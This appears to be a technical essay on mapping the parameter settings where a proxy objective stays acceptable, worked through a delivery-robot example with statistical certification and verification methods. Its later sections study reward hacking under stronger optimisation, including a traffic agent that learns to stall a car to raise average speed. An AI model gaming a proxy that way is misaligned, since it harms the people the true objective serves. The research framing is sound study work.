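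If losses have a ceiling, the damage from unseen events can still be bounded. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new run is worse than the worst of n independent runs is at most about 3/n. If M is the largest possible loss, such runs add no more than 3M/(nα) to the tail loss. For example, if the robot's motor cannot exceed a speed of 5, M is 3.5, and after 1,000 runs unseen events can add up to 0.21 to the worst-5% tail loss. The nominal setting has a margin of only 0.06, and reducing the bound to that level takes 3,500 runs. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble the conditions of use. If losses can be arbitrarily large, no number of runs can bound the tail loss, and stronger optimisation can make this problem worse when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A mechanical speed limiter may therefore help bound the robot's tail loss more than several thousand extra simulations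 would.

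## Drawing the feasibility map

Testing shows whether the proxy is acceptable at the settings tried, and the analyst has to infer the rest. Methods for this differ mainly in what they guarantee about the untried settings. Stronger guarantees require more runs or more knowledge of the system.

### The robot's two maps

For the delivery robot, we can work out the true map and check each method against it. As before, a runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and b from 2/3 to 2. With the speed limits alone, the robot passes in 75% of this box. Adding the tail-loss limit of 0.4 lowers the upper edge of the acceptable region from a = 1.5b to a = 1.048b. The area above that edge grows from 6.25% to 23% of the box. The robot is still too slow in 18.75%, so it now passes in 58%.

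Here are both maps at 25 settings. "Fast" and "slow" mean that the chosen speed breaks a speed limit, and "tail" means that only the tail loss is too high.

Speed limits alone:

| | b = 0.67 | b = 1 | b = 1.33 | b = 1.67 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | fast | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| a = 1.25 | fast | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| a = 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| a = 0.75 | pass | pass | pass | slow | slow |
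| a = 0.5 | pass | pass | slow | slow | slow |

Speed limits and tail-loss limit:

| | b = 0.67 | b = 1 | b = 1.33 | b = 1.67 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | fast | tail | tail | pass | pass |
| a = 1.25 | fast | tail | pass | pass | pass |
| a = 1 | tail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| a = 0.75 | tail | pass | pass | slow | slow |
| a = 0.5 | pass | pass | slow | slow | slow |

The nominal setting, a = b = 1, passes on both maps. On the second map, the neighbouring settings above it and to its left fail.

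### Grids

To make a grid map, the analyst picks a few values of each parameter, tests every combination and marks it as a pass or a failure. Cavallo and Demiralp (2018), in *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration*, call this kind of picture a "feasibility map". Their program checks a user's constraints at each point of a regular grid and interpolates the shading between points, so the map's accuracy depends on the grid spacing.

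The robot's grid roughly estimates how much of the box passes. It gives 72% on the first map and 52% on the second, while the true figures are 75% and 58%. It is worse at locating the edge. On the second map, we know only that the edge lies between the last pass and the first failure, and the obvious guess is halfway.

| b | Last a that passes | First a that fails | Halfway guess | True edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
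| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.699 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.048 |
| 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.398 |

The guess at b = 1 is the dangerous one because a = 1.125 gives a tail loss of 0.495 there, almost a quarter over the limit.

Interpolating the measured losses works better than interpolating the verdicts. At b = 1, the tail loss is 0.34 for a = 1 and 0.65 for a = 1.25. A straight line between them crosses 0.4 at a = 1.048, which is exactly the correct value. At b = 0.67, the same method gives 0.681 instead of 0.699, because the loss starts to rise faster partway between the two grid points. Testing the midpoint between neighboring grid points with different verdicts narrows each gap further.

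With ten parameters instead of two, a grid with five values per parameter would have almost ten million settings. A grid can also miss a feature that fits between its points. In TurnTrout's example of odd jobs, the worker mows the lawn only when R is between 0.05 and 0.12. A grid that starts at zero and has steps of 0.15 has no points in that interval.

### Random samples and boxes

Random sampling avoids the rapid growth in the number of runs, because the precision of the overall pass rate depends on how many settings are sampled, not on how many parameters there are. A thousand random settings would estimate the robot's 58% pass rate to within about three percentage points. The analyst then needs a way to describe where the passing settings lie in the parameter space.

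Regional sensitivity analysis, which George Hornberger and Robert Spear developed around 1980 for environmental models, does this one parameter at a time:

1. Draw settings at random from the whole range and run the system at each.
2. Split the settings into those that pass and those that fail.
3. For each parameter, compare its distribution in the two groups. A common measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

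On the second robot map, 21% of passing settings have b below 1.06, compared with 42% of failing ones. This is the largest gap for b, at 0.22, and the largest gap for a is 0.15. Both gaps would stand out clearly from chance with 1,000 runs but not reliably with 100, because chance alone then produces gaps of up to about 0.28 in 95% of samples.

Both gaps are modest, even though a and b together determine whether a setting passes. The comparison can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1 and a setting passes if their product is negative. Half of the settings pass at every value of x₁, and the same is true of x₂, so neither parameter shows a gap. Like Sobol indices, these gaps help to rank parameters but do not locate the boundary. Comparing combinations of parameters sometimes helps too. For the robot's ratio a/b, the gap is 0.55.

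The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher devised the patient rule induction method, which produces an actual region. It starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of remaining runs that pass. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one bad cut does little damage. If each slice is a tenth of the robot's box, the first cut removes the settings with b below 0.8, of which only 27% pass. This raises the share of passing settings in the box from 58% to 62%.

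The result is a series of shrinking boxes, each with two scores. Coverage is the share of all passing runs that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that pass. Policy analysts use the method for scenario discovery, usually with the roles reversed, to find simple descriptions of the conditions in which a plan fails. For the robot, three possible boxes show the trade-off:

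| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| a from 0.5 to 1.5, b from 0.67 to 2 | 100% | 58% |
| a from 0.75 to 1.5, b from 1 to 2 | 76% | 79% |
| a from 1 to 1.5, b from 1.431 to 2 | 37% | 100% |

The last box is the largest in which every setting passes, and it excludes the nominal setting. No large box fits well, because the acceptable region is a diagonal wedge and the sides of a box run parallel to the axes. If the analyst includes a/b as a candidate variable, a single range from 0.5 to 1.048 has full coverage and full density, but the analyst must first suspect that the ratio matters.

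A density measured on the same runs that chose the box is also too favourable, because the method searches for a box that happens to contain few failures. Fixing the box and then testing it on fresh random settings corrects this. Even after 300 passes in a row, about 1% of the box could still fail, and those failures could form a single region in one corner.

### Runs chosen near the boundary

Grids and random samples use many runs on settings whose verdict was never in doubt. Level-set estimation instead fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ at every untried setting. The standard deviation is small close to earlier runs and larger further away. For a limit c, the procedure in *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023), which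 looks for flaws in materials, goes roughly as follows:

1. Fit the model to the runs so far.
2. Mark a setting as acceptable if the whole interval μ ± 1.96σ is below c, as unacceptable if the whole interval is above c, and as undecided otherwise.
3. Run the system at the setting with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ − c|. This "straddle" score is high where the prediction is close to the limit and also uncertain.
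4. Repeat until no setting is undecided or the runs have run out.

We can do this by hand for the robot if we hold b at 1 and use one of the simplest Gaussian processes. Between neighbouring tested values a₁ and a₂, its prediction is a straight line and its standard deviation is

σ = s·√( (a − a₁)(a₂ − a) / (a₂ − a₁) ),

where s is a scale that we choose in advance. Take s = 0.3. The tail loss is 0 at a = 0.5 and 0.96 at a = 1.5, so the prediction first crosses 0.4 at a = 0.917. The straddle score is highest there, and a run gives a tail loss of 0.25. The crossing moves to 1.040, where a run gives 0.389. It then moves to 1.048, which is the true edge. Four runs have located it, whereas a grid with five values of a placed it only between 1 and 1.25. (The speed of this success is partly luck, because the robot's tail loss happens to be a straight line around the edge.)

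However, while the model marks everything above 1.20 as unacceptable and almost everything below 0.96 as acceptable, most values in between remain undecided. The straddle score therefore puts the next run at about 1.08. A rule that always picked the setting with the least certain verdict would choose 1.048 and then stay near it. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes this problem. At a setting very close to the limit, the two verdicts remain about equally likely even when the model's estimate of the value is already quite precise. A rule that picked only the largest σ would instead use runs on settings far from the limit.

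Settings exactly on the boundary may never be classified, so these methods usually need a tolerance. In *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019), every setting is classified once the model's uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance everywhere. A setting that misses its limit by less than the tolerance may then be misclassified.

The main weakness is the assumption of smoothness. If we had chosen s = 0.1, every standard deviation would be a third as large and the undecided range would be narrower, even though we had no new evidence. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that a Gaussian process is a suitable stand-in if the quantity is at least continuous. Quantities that depend on a proxy's weights often aren't continuous, because the system switches policy when the weights cross from one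 tile to the next, and the outcome can jump. The robot's breach rate jumps when a/b passes 0.9375. A smooth model fitted to runs on both sides would predict a gradual rise and could put the edge well away from the jump.

MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* describes a similar way to choose tests for AI systems. The program, SEED-SET, uses the results of earlier simulations to pick the next scenario in which to test, for example, a system that manages a power grid. A language model stands in for the people who would judge whether each result is fair. SEED-SET found more than twice as many of the most useful test cases as the baseline methods in the same time. Its developers still need a user study to learn whether those cases help people make decisions. Outside a simulator, the exploration itself also has to stay safe, because some runs chosen near the boundary will fall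 on the wrong side of it.

### Settings certified by a test

A model's interval is only as good as its assumptions about the shape of the outcome. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid such assumptions by treating each setting as a separate statistical hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the setting is unacceptable, and the setting goes on the map only if the data reject it. The steps are:

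1. Choose a finite list of settings, a limit on the average loss, and an error rate δ, such as 5%.
2. Test every setting on fresh data and calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of results at least this good if the setting were in fact unacceptable.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, and keep the settings that survive.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the method keeps is acceptable. Designers can then choose whichever they prefer, even if they use the same data to choose. If the method keeps no settings, it returns an empty list.

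The correction matters because the chance of making at least one false claim grows with the number of tests. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, calculate that this chance is 39.5% for 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false claim. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings and requires each p-value to be below the result.

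To use this for the robot, we have to turn the tail loss into an average. The formula for the tail loss takes a minimum over v, so any fixed v gives an upper bound. With v = 0, the worst-5% tail loss is at most 20 times the average loss, and an average loss of at most 0.02 guarantees a tail loss of at most 0.4. If the motor again has a top speed of 5, dividing by 3.5 puts every loss between 0 and 1. Let r be the measured average on this scale and t the limit. If r is below t, a valid p-value after n runs is

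p = exp(−n·h), where h = r·ln(r/t) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − t)).

The speed limits need no test, since a/b gives the chosen speed exactly. Of the 25 grid settings, 18 meet these limits, so the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/18, or 0.28%. The table shows how many runs a setting needs if the measured average equals the true one.

| Chosen speed | Runs for one test at 5% | Runs with Bonferroni for 18 settings |
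|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 5,600 | 11,000 |
| 0.9375 | 7,700 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 86,000 |

Testing 18 settings instead of one only doubles the runs needed at each. Being close to the limit increases the number far more, and the nominal setting needs about 20 times as many runs as one with a speed of 0.75. The number also depends on the choice of p-value. Farzaneh and Simeone's simplest p-value, exp(−2n(t − r)²), would need about 230,000 runs at a speed of 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction, because it doesn't account for losses being rare.

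Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The analyst orders the settings from most to least promising before seeing the data, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A false claim is possible only if the first unacceptable setting in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. For the robot, we can go from the slowest speed to the fastest. With 8,000 runs per setting, this certifies 12 of the 13 acceptable grid settings, whereas Bonferroni certifies 10. The nominal setting is still not certified. But one unlucky result early on ends the procedure, however good the remaining settings are.

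When there are several limits, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the largest of a setting's p-values, so a setting must pass every limit and the number of limits needs no extra correction. One of their examples maps two thresholds in an image classifier. The first determines when the classifier rejects a picture as unfamiliar, and the second determines how many labels it offers for the rest. The classifier may reject at most 5% of familiar pictures, and its labels may miss the right answer for at most 1% of the pictures it accepts. With about a million pairs of thresholds in the grid and an allowed error rate of 10%, Bonferroni would require p-values below one in ten million. They instead used a graph that passes each certified pair's error allowance on to its neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this method broke one of the limits about 10% of the time, in line with the allowed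 rate.

That map needed only 8,000 labelled pictures, because the classifier stays fixed and the same pictures can be reused for every pair of thresholds. Farzaneh and Simeone restrict their account to settings like these thresholds, which developers can change after training. Reward weights are harder to map because each setting needs its own training run, and the certificate covers only the policy that run produces.

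Later work is mostly about certifying more settings with fewer runs. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) first discards settings that another setting beats on every measure, then tests the rest in a fixed sequence. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a newer version that arranges the settings in a graph according to prior beliefs about which are more reliable. Bad prior beliefs make it less efficient but do not invalidate the guarantee. This version controls the false discovery rate, which allows some certified settings to be unacceptable as long as their expected share is at most δ. This seems reasonable for choosing which regions to study further, but it is less suitable for choosing one setting to deploy, because that setting may be one of the unacceptable ones.

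Farzaneh and Simeone also describe an adaptive version, which tests promising settings first and can stop at any time. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the setting is acceptable. If the limit on the breach rate is 2%, a suitable stake multiplies the money by 1.01 after each clean run and by 0.51 after each breach. If the setting is unacceptable, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 certifies the setting at the 5% level. This takes 302 clean runs if there are no breaches, and each breach adds about 68 clean runs to the total needed. If the true breach rate is 1%, certification typically takes around 960 runs. Testers can keep adding runs after seeing a breach, which would invalidate an ordinary test. To certify one of 18 settings with the Bonferroni correction, the money has to reach 360.

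All these guarantees apply only to the settings on the list, and they assume that the test data resemble the conditions of use. Certificates for a = 1 and a = 1.25 at b = 2 do not cover a = 1.1 without a further argument. For the robot, that argument is easy because the speed always rises with a.

### Exact and verified regions

If there is a formula for the outcome, it is sometimes possible to settle every setting at once. Chan and Maaz do this for their health models, and one of their examples shows what can go wrong between grid points. A patient is healthy, sick or dead. A healthy period is worth 1 and a sick one 0.5. In each period, a healthy patient falls sick with probability 0.4, and a sick one recovers with probability 0.1. Two probabilities vary: x, that a healthy patient stays healthy, and y, that a sick patient stays sick. The total reward must be at least 3. For a patient who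 starts healthy, this works out as

1.32 − y ≥ 3(1 − x)(1 − y).

At x = 0.3, a grid with steps of 0.1 shows a failure at y = 0.7 and a pass at y = 0.8. The true boundary is at 0.709, so almost all of the interval between them is acceptable. A grid can also make failing settings look acceptable, because the acceptable region is not convex. The setting x = 0.6, y = 0 passes with a total of 3.33, and x = 0, y = 0.9 passes with a total of 5, but the setting halfway between them fails with a total of only 2.17. An analyst who joined the passing points and shaded the area inside would wrongly include it. Chan and Maaz point out that nobody can know in advance how fine a grid would have to be.

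They also re-analysed a study of drones that carry defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest. Three numbers were uncertain: the cost of the drones as a multiple m of the estimate, the probability u that someone uses the defibrillator, and the first-year death rate q among patients who leave hospital in perfect health. Apart from a few extreme cases, the network is cost-effective if

m ≤ u(154.46 − 132.46q).

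If drones cost five times the estimate and q is at its usual value of 0.013, u needs to reach only 3.3%. A five-point grid shows a failure at 0 and a pass at 25%, so an analyst who trusts only the tested passes would wrongly reject values between 3.3% and 25%. With u at its usual value of 45.7%, drones could cost almost 70 times the estimate and still pass under the formula.

The method builds a tree of cells. It first divides the possible transition probabilities, then adds the rewards one at a time. Within a cell, the boundary crosses the range of each new reward at most once, so each reward adds at most four branches. Testing one sample point per cell then determines whether the whole cell passes. The number of cells still grows exponentially, and ten rewards alone can multiply it by about a million. Chan and Maaz prove that even deciding whether any setting passes is NP-hard. The method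 also requires the outcome to be a ratio of polynomials in the parameters, which rules out most systems that learn.

Region verification gives up some exactness to handle larger problems. It applies to parametric Markov chains, which are models with random moves whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that crosses five types of terrain to deliver a package, with a different chance of slipping on each. Once all five chances have values, a standard calculation gives the expected number of steps. Drawing a map requires checking whether that number meets a limit across an entire range of chances.

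One way to test a range of parameter values is to let every state choose its own value of each parameter from the range and calculate the best and worst results. If the worst result is acceptable, every value in the range is acceptable, and if the best result is unacceptable, no value in the range is. Otherwise, the analyst splits the range and tests each part.

Suppose a robot turns left with probability p at each of two junctions and reaches its charger only if it turns left and then right. Its chance of success is p(1 − p), and we require at least 0.2. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance is never below 0.24, so the whole range is acceptable. If we relax the problem by letting the junctions use different values of p, the worst case falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is below 0.2 and leaves the range undecided. After we split the range at 0.5, the worst case in each half is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2,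 so both halves pass. The relaxation may require more splits to reach a verdict, but any verdict it gives is correct.

The same idea works for the delivery robot. Within any rectangle of weights, the speed is highest with the largest a and smallest b, and lowest with the smallest a and largest b. The 25 grid points divide the box into 16 rectangles. On the second map, checking these two corners of each rectangle proves that 4 are acceptable and 2 unacceptable, and leaves 10 undecided. Splitting every rectangle into four gives 64, of which 27 are acceptable, 17 unacceptable and 20 undecided. This reduces the undecided share of the box from 63% to 31%, and each further split would roughly halve it again. Unlike a pass at a grid point, a proof covers every setting inside its rectangle.

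The proof is about the model, and the model's numbers may be wrong. Badings and colleagues' vehicle needs an average of 25.5 steps if its chances of slipping are estimated from limited samples, but 21.6 if the true chances are used. If the limit were 24 steps, a figure that is not from their paper, the vehicle would fail on the estimates but pass in reality. They also calculate which terrain is most worth sampling again. One more sample of the first terrain, which has only 12, should lower the upper bound on the expected time by 2.7 steps. One more sample of the fourth, which already has 60, should lower it by only 0.07, even though the expected time is most sensitive to that terrain.

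### Average outcomes and the chance of meeting every limit

These methods can map different quantities, often the average of each measure. The analyst draws one map per measure, overlays them and keeps the area where every average meets its limit. The statistician John Peterson criticised this practice in drug manufacturing, where the "design space" is the set of process settings that should give a product of acceptable quality. He proposed instead mapping the probability that a product meets all its specifications at once.

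The two maps can differ greatly. If a measure varies symmetrically around its average, half of the runs violate its limit at the edge of the average map, where the average equals the limit. Where the edges for two such measures cross, only a quarter of the runs satisfy both limits if the measures are independent. Failures can also be common further inside. If three independent measures each follow a bell curve and average one standard deviation inside their limits, each limit holds in 84% of runs, but all three hold together in only 60%. For all three to hold in 95% of runs, each average would need to be about 2.1 standard deviations inside its limit.

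The joint figure also depends on whether the failures coincide. In the example with three measures, it could range from 52%, if no run fails more than one limit, to 84%, if every run that fails one limit fails all three. Separate averages or pass rates don't show where in this range it falls, so the analyst has to check every limit within each run. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, 2025) gives a related example with 19 solutions to a problem with three objectives. No solution scores above 50 on all three, but neither the correlations nor the plots of each pair of objectives show this.

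For the delivery robot, the average actual speed is 1.032 times the chosen speed. A map that limited the average to 1.5 would accept chosen speeds up to 1.45. At 1.45, 3% of runs contain a breach and the tail loss is 0.9, more than twice its limit.

A probability map can also show either of two probabilities, and it should be labelled with the one it shows. The first is the probability that a run meets every limit, which is a property of the setting and does not change with more testing. The second is the probability that the setting is acceptable, given what the analyst knows, and more testing moves it towards 0 or 1. If 97% of runs at a setting are clean, the setting may be certainly acceptable, certainly unacceptable or undecided, depending on the limit and the number of runs.

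### Undecided settings

Any map based on a finite number of noisy runs has settings where the evidence is too weak to tell a pass from a failure. If the analyst has to mark each as one or the other, the map looks equally certain everywhere, even though its errors are concentrated near the boundary between passing and failing settings. Designers often want to operate near that boundary, since a faster robot delivers more parcels.

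For the robot, 10,000 ordinary runs per setting give a 95% margin of error of about 0.065 in the tail loss near the edge. The tail loss rises by 1.24 for each unit of speed, so settings with a/b between about 1.00 and 1.10 remain undecided. On the resulting map, 55% of the box is acceptable, 39% is unacceptable and 6% is undecided. Halving the width of the undecided band would take four times as many runs.

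If a setting has both a good and a bad equilibrium, like the one in Pinter's economic model, more runs won't determine whether it is acceptable. The analyst can count it as unacceptable or add the starting point as a parameter. Settings that nobody has tested, and where no model or proof applies, should also count as undecided. An analyst who uses the map to approve settings must not approve undecided ones.

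### Moving the limits

The limits are often rounded guesses. Threshold analysis can be used to check how much the map depends on them, just as it can for inputs. If the losses have been stored, this requires no new runs. The original limit still determines the verdict.

| Limit on tail loss | Highest acceptable speed | Share of the box that passes | Nominal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 41% | fails |
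| 0.3 | 0.97 | 53% | fails |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 58% | passes |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 63% | passes |

As the limit varies, the share of settings that pass changes gradually and the acceptable region keeps its shape. The result for the nominal setting is more sensitive, since it goes from pass to fail when the limit falls below 0.34. Each setting has a critical limit like this, equal to its tail loss. A contour map of tail loss therefore shows the acceptable region for every possible limit, so readers who disagree about the limit can use the same map.

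When a limit stands for people's preferences, moving it can have a much larger effect. MIT News reports that the scenarios SEED-SET selected changed drastically when its developers altered the users' preferences. The developers took this as a sign that the program responds properly. It also means that tests chosen for one group's preferences may be a poor guide to what another group would accept.

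A limit on the robot's breach rate affects the map differently from a limit on its tail loss. Any breach-rate limit from 1% to just under 3% gives the same map, in which 51% of the box passes. A limit of 3% raises this to 75%. The choice between 2% and 3% therefore determines whether the robot may drive at 0.94 or at 1.5.

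## How stronger optimisation moves the boundary

The robot's maps all assume that the robot finds the exact peak of its score. A system that searches less thoroughly ends up at a different point, so a weight that is safe for a weak optimiser may be unsafe for a strong one. A map of a proxy therefore needs optimisation strength as an axis.

### Best-of-n selection on the robot

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Developers use it with language models, which can write many answers to the same question. The number n is a convenient measure of optimisation strength.

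Suppose the delivery robot has a planner that proposes speeds spread evenly between 0.55 and 1.55. The robot draws n proposals and keeps the best-scoring one. To keep the numbers simple, we leave out slopes and sensor faults, count any speed above 1.5 as a breach, and accept a breach rate of up to 10%. Suppose also that we know the true objective, which we usually don't. A delivery's value equals its speed if the speed is at most 1.5, and is zero otherwise.

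With a = b = 1, the score peaks at a speed of 1, so the robot keeps the proposal closest to 1. It breaches the limit only if all n proposals are above 1.5, which happens with probability 0.05ⁿ. With a = 2 and b = 1, the score peaks at 2, beyond every proposal, so the robot keeps the fastest one. One proposal above 1.5 is then enough to breach the limit, so the breach rate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Candidates n | Breach rate at a = 1 | Breach rate at a = 2 | Average proxy score at a = 2 | Average true value at a = 2 |
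|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.51 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 40% | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 92% | 1.89 | 0.11 |

More search makes the nominal setting safer and a = 2 more dangerous. At a = 2, the proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the true value peaks at three candidates and then falls sharply.

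The boundary of the acceptable region also moves. With two candidates, every value of a/b passes. With three, values above about 1.43 fail. With 50, the boundary is at 1.48, and it approaches 1.5 as the search becomes exact, because a better search is less likely to overshoot a peak just inside the limit.

Testing the planner alone gives a bound on the breach rate that holds for all weights. The chosen proposal can breach the limit only if at least one of the n proposals would, so the breach rate is at most n times the planner's rate for a single proposal. If 2,995 clean runs show that the planner breaches at most 0.1% of the time, best-of-10 breaches at most 1% of the time at every setting of a and b. The bound is too loose to be useful when n is large, and it doesn't apply to training that changes the planner.

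### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of how optimisation strength affects flawed proxies. They wrote nine flawed proxies, each paired with a formula for the true reward, for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the agent's network (by a factor of 100 to 10,000), the length of training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

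As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and suddenly for four of those. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption to the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average commute got longer, though, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

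Four of the proxies contained the right terms with the wrong weights. Only one of these, which penalised lane changes too little, failed as the networks grew. The Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did not fail with larger networks, but it did worse with longer training, after an initial period in which both the proxy and true rewards rose. A map made for one kind of optimisation strength, such as network size, may therefore not apply to another, such as training length.

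When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent act more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. The two rewards were also positively correlated across runs in most of the cases they examined, including some where the true reward dropped. They conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch such failures. An analyst mapping where a proxy stays acceptable therefore can't assume that a setting that passes with two network sizes will pass with a third. The study doesn't show how often real proxies fail, because the researchers chose the nine flaws themselves.

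### Overoptimisation curves and the hacking threshold

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They optimised against a proxy reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. They then compared its scores with a "gold" reward from another fixed reward model, which also supplied the preferences for training the proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Because both rewards came from models, the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and human judgement could diverge from both.

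Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the shape of this curve mathematically. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the original model's outputs. The chance that n random outputs all fall below percentile u is uⁿ, so the percentile that best-of-n selects has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward is

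f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Their theorem states that f has at most one turning point under these conditions:

- Greater optimisation strength shifts probability steadily towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the stronger density to the weaker one rises with u.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with strength is continuous and strictly increasing in u. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + ln u.
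- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

The true reward can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, the strength at the peak is the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, the threshold satisfies

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

For the robot at a = 2, the solution is n = 2.84, which rounds to the three candidates in the table.

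The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an output is good (r = 1) if its proxy percentile is between 50% and 90% or in the top 0.1%, and bad (r = 0) otherwise. This reward meets all the theorem's conditions, but the share of good outputs rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 45, and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if r(u) itself has at most one turning point, as in the robot example. Otherwise, a system can pass with few candidates and with very many but fail in between.

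Khalaf and colleagues turn their condition into a procedure called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of outputs and score each with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Estimate the integral above for trial values of n, and search for the value at which it is zero.
4. Round the result to a whole number of candidates.

They also tune a softer form of selection, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). All candidates are equally likely when λ = 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

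One test, on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except at the top of its range. From around 50 candidates, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, even when the proxy and true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of responses. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on up to 80,000 preferences, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. When the gold reward rose and then fell, stopping at the threshold preserved its peak. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

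HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which designers usually lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model or a more expensive reward model could supply the scores. The threshold is then where that model's score peaks, but the true reward may peak earlier.

### Allowing for every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume less knowledge of the true reward. They start from a reference policy that designers already trust, and assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy visits. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption.

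Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let χ² be the average squared ratio of the new policy's visiting frequencies to the reference policy's, minus 1. The true reward then improves by at least

r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²).

Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally between four situations, two with a proxy reward of 1 and two with −1, and r is 0.8. One new policy spends 40% of its time in each of the good situations and 10% in each of the bad ones. Its average proxy reward is 0.6, χ² is 0.36, and the lower bound on its improvement is 0.48. Another spends 70% of its time in one good situation and 10% in each of the other three. Its average proxy reward is also 0.6, but χ² is 1.08 and the bound drops to −0.03. The second policy relies mostly on one good situation, which the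 proxy may overrate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including three from Pan and colleagues' study. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with an earlier method that penalises χ² directly, and their true rewards were competitive. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they also sampled 1,000 sets of weights for the true reward at each of several correlations. At most of these correlations, their policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less.

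The guarantee depends on knowing r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They picked values between 0.3 and 0.9 by grid search. The guarantee also covers only situations that the reference policy visits. In other situations the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, and strong optimisers are good at finding them.

### Errors that do no harm

A proxy can be wrong without misleading the optimiser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the best one sampled, whatever the value of n.

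Some errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version of their model, an output's preference score rises at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, mediocre output can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one.

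In one of their examples, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the rest −1. Suppose (these probabilities are invented) that the model starts with a 1% chance of producing the best output and a 20% chance of producing the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.62. The push on each output is its probability times its advantage over that average, which is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best output and 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre output and can stay there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, its advantage disappears and the policy moves towards the best one.

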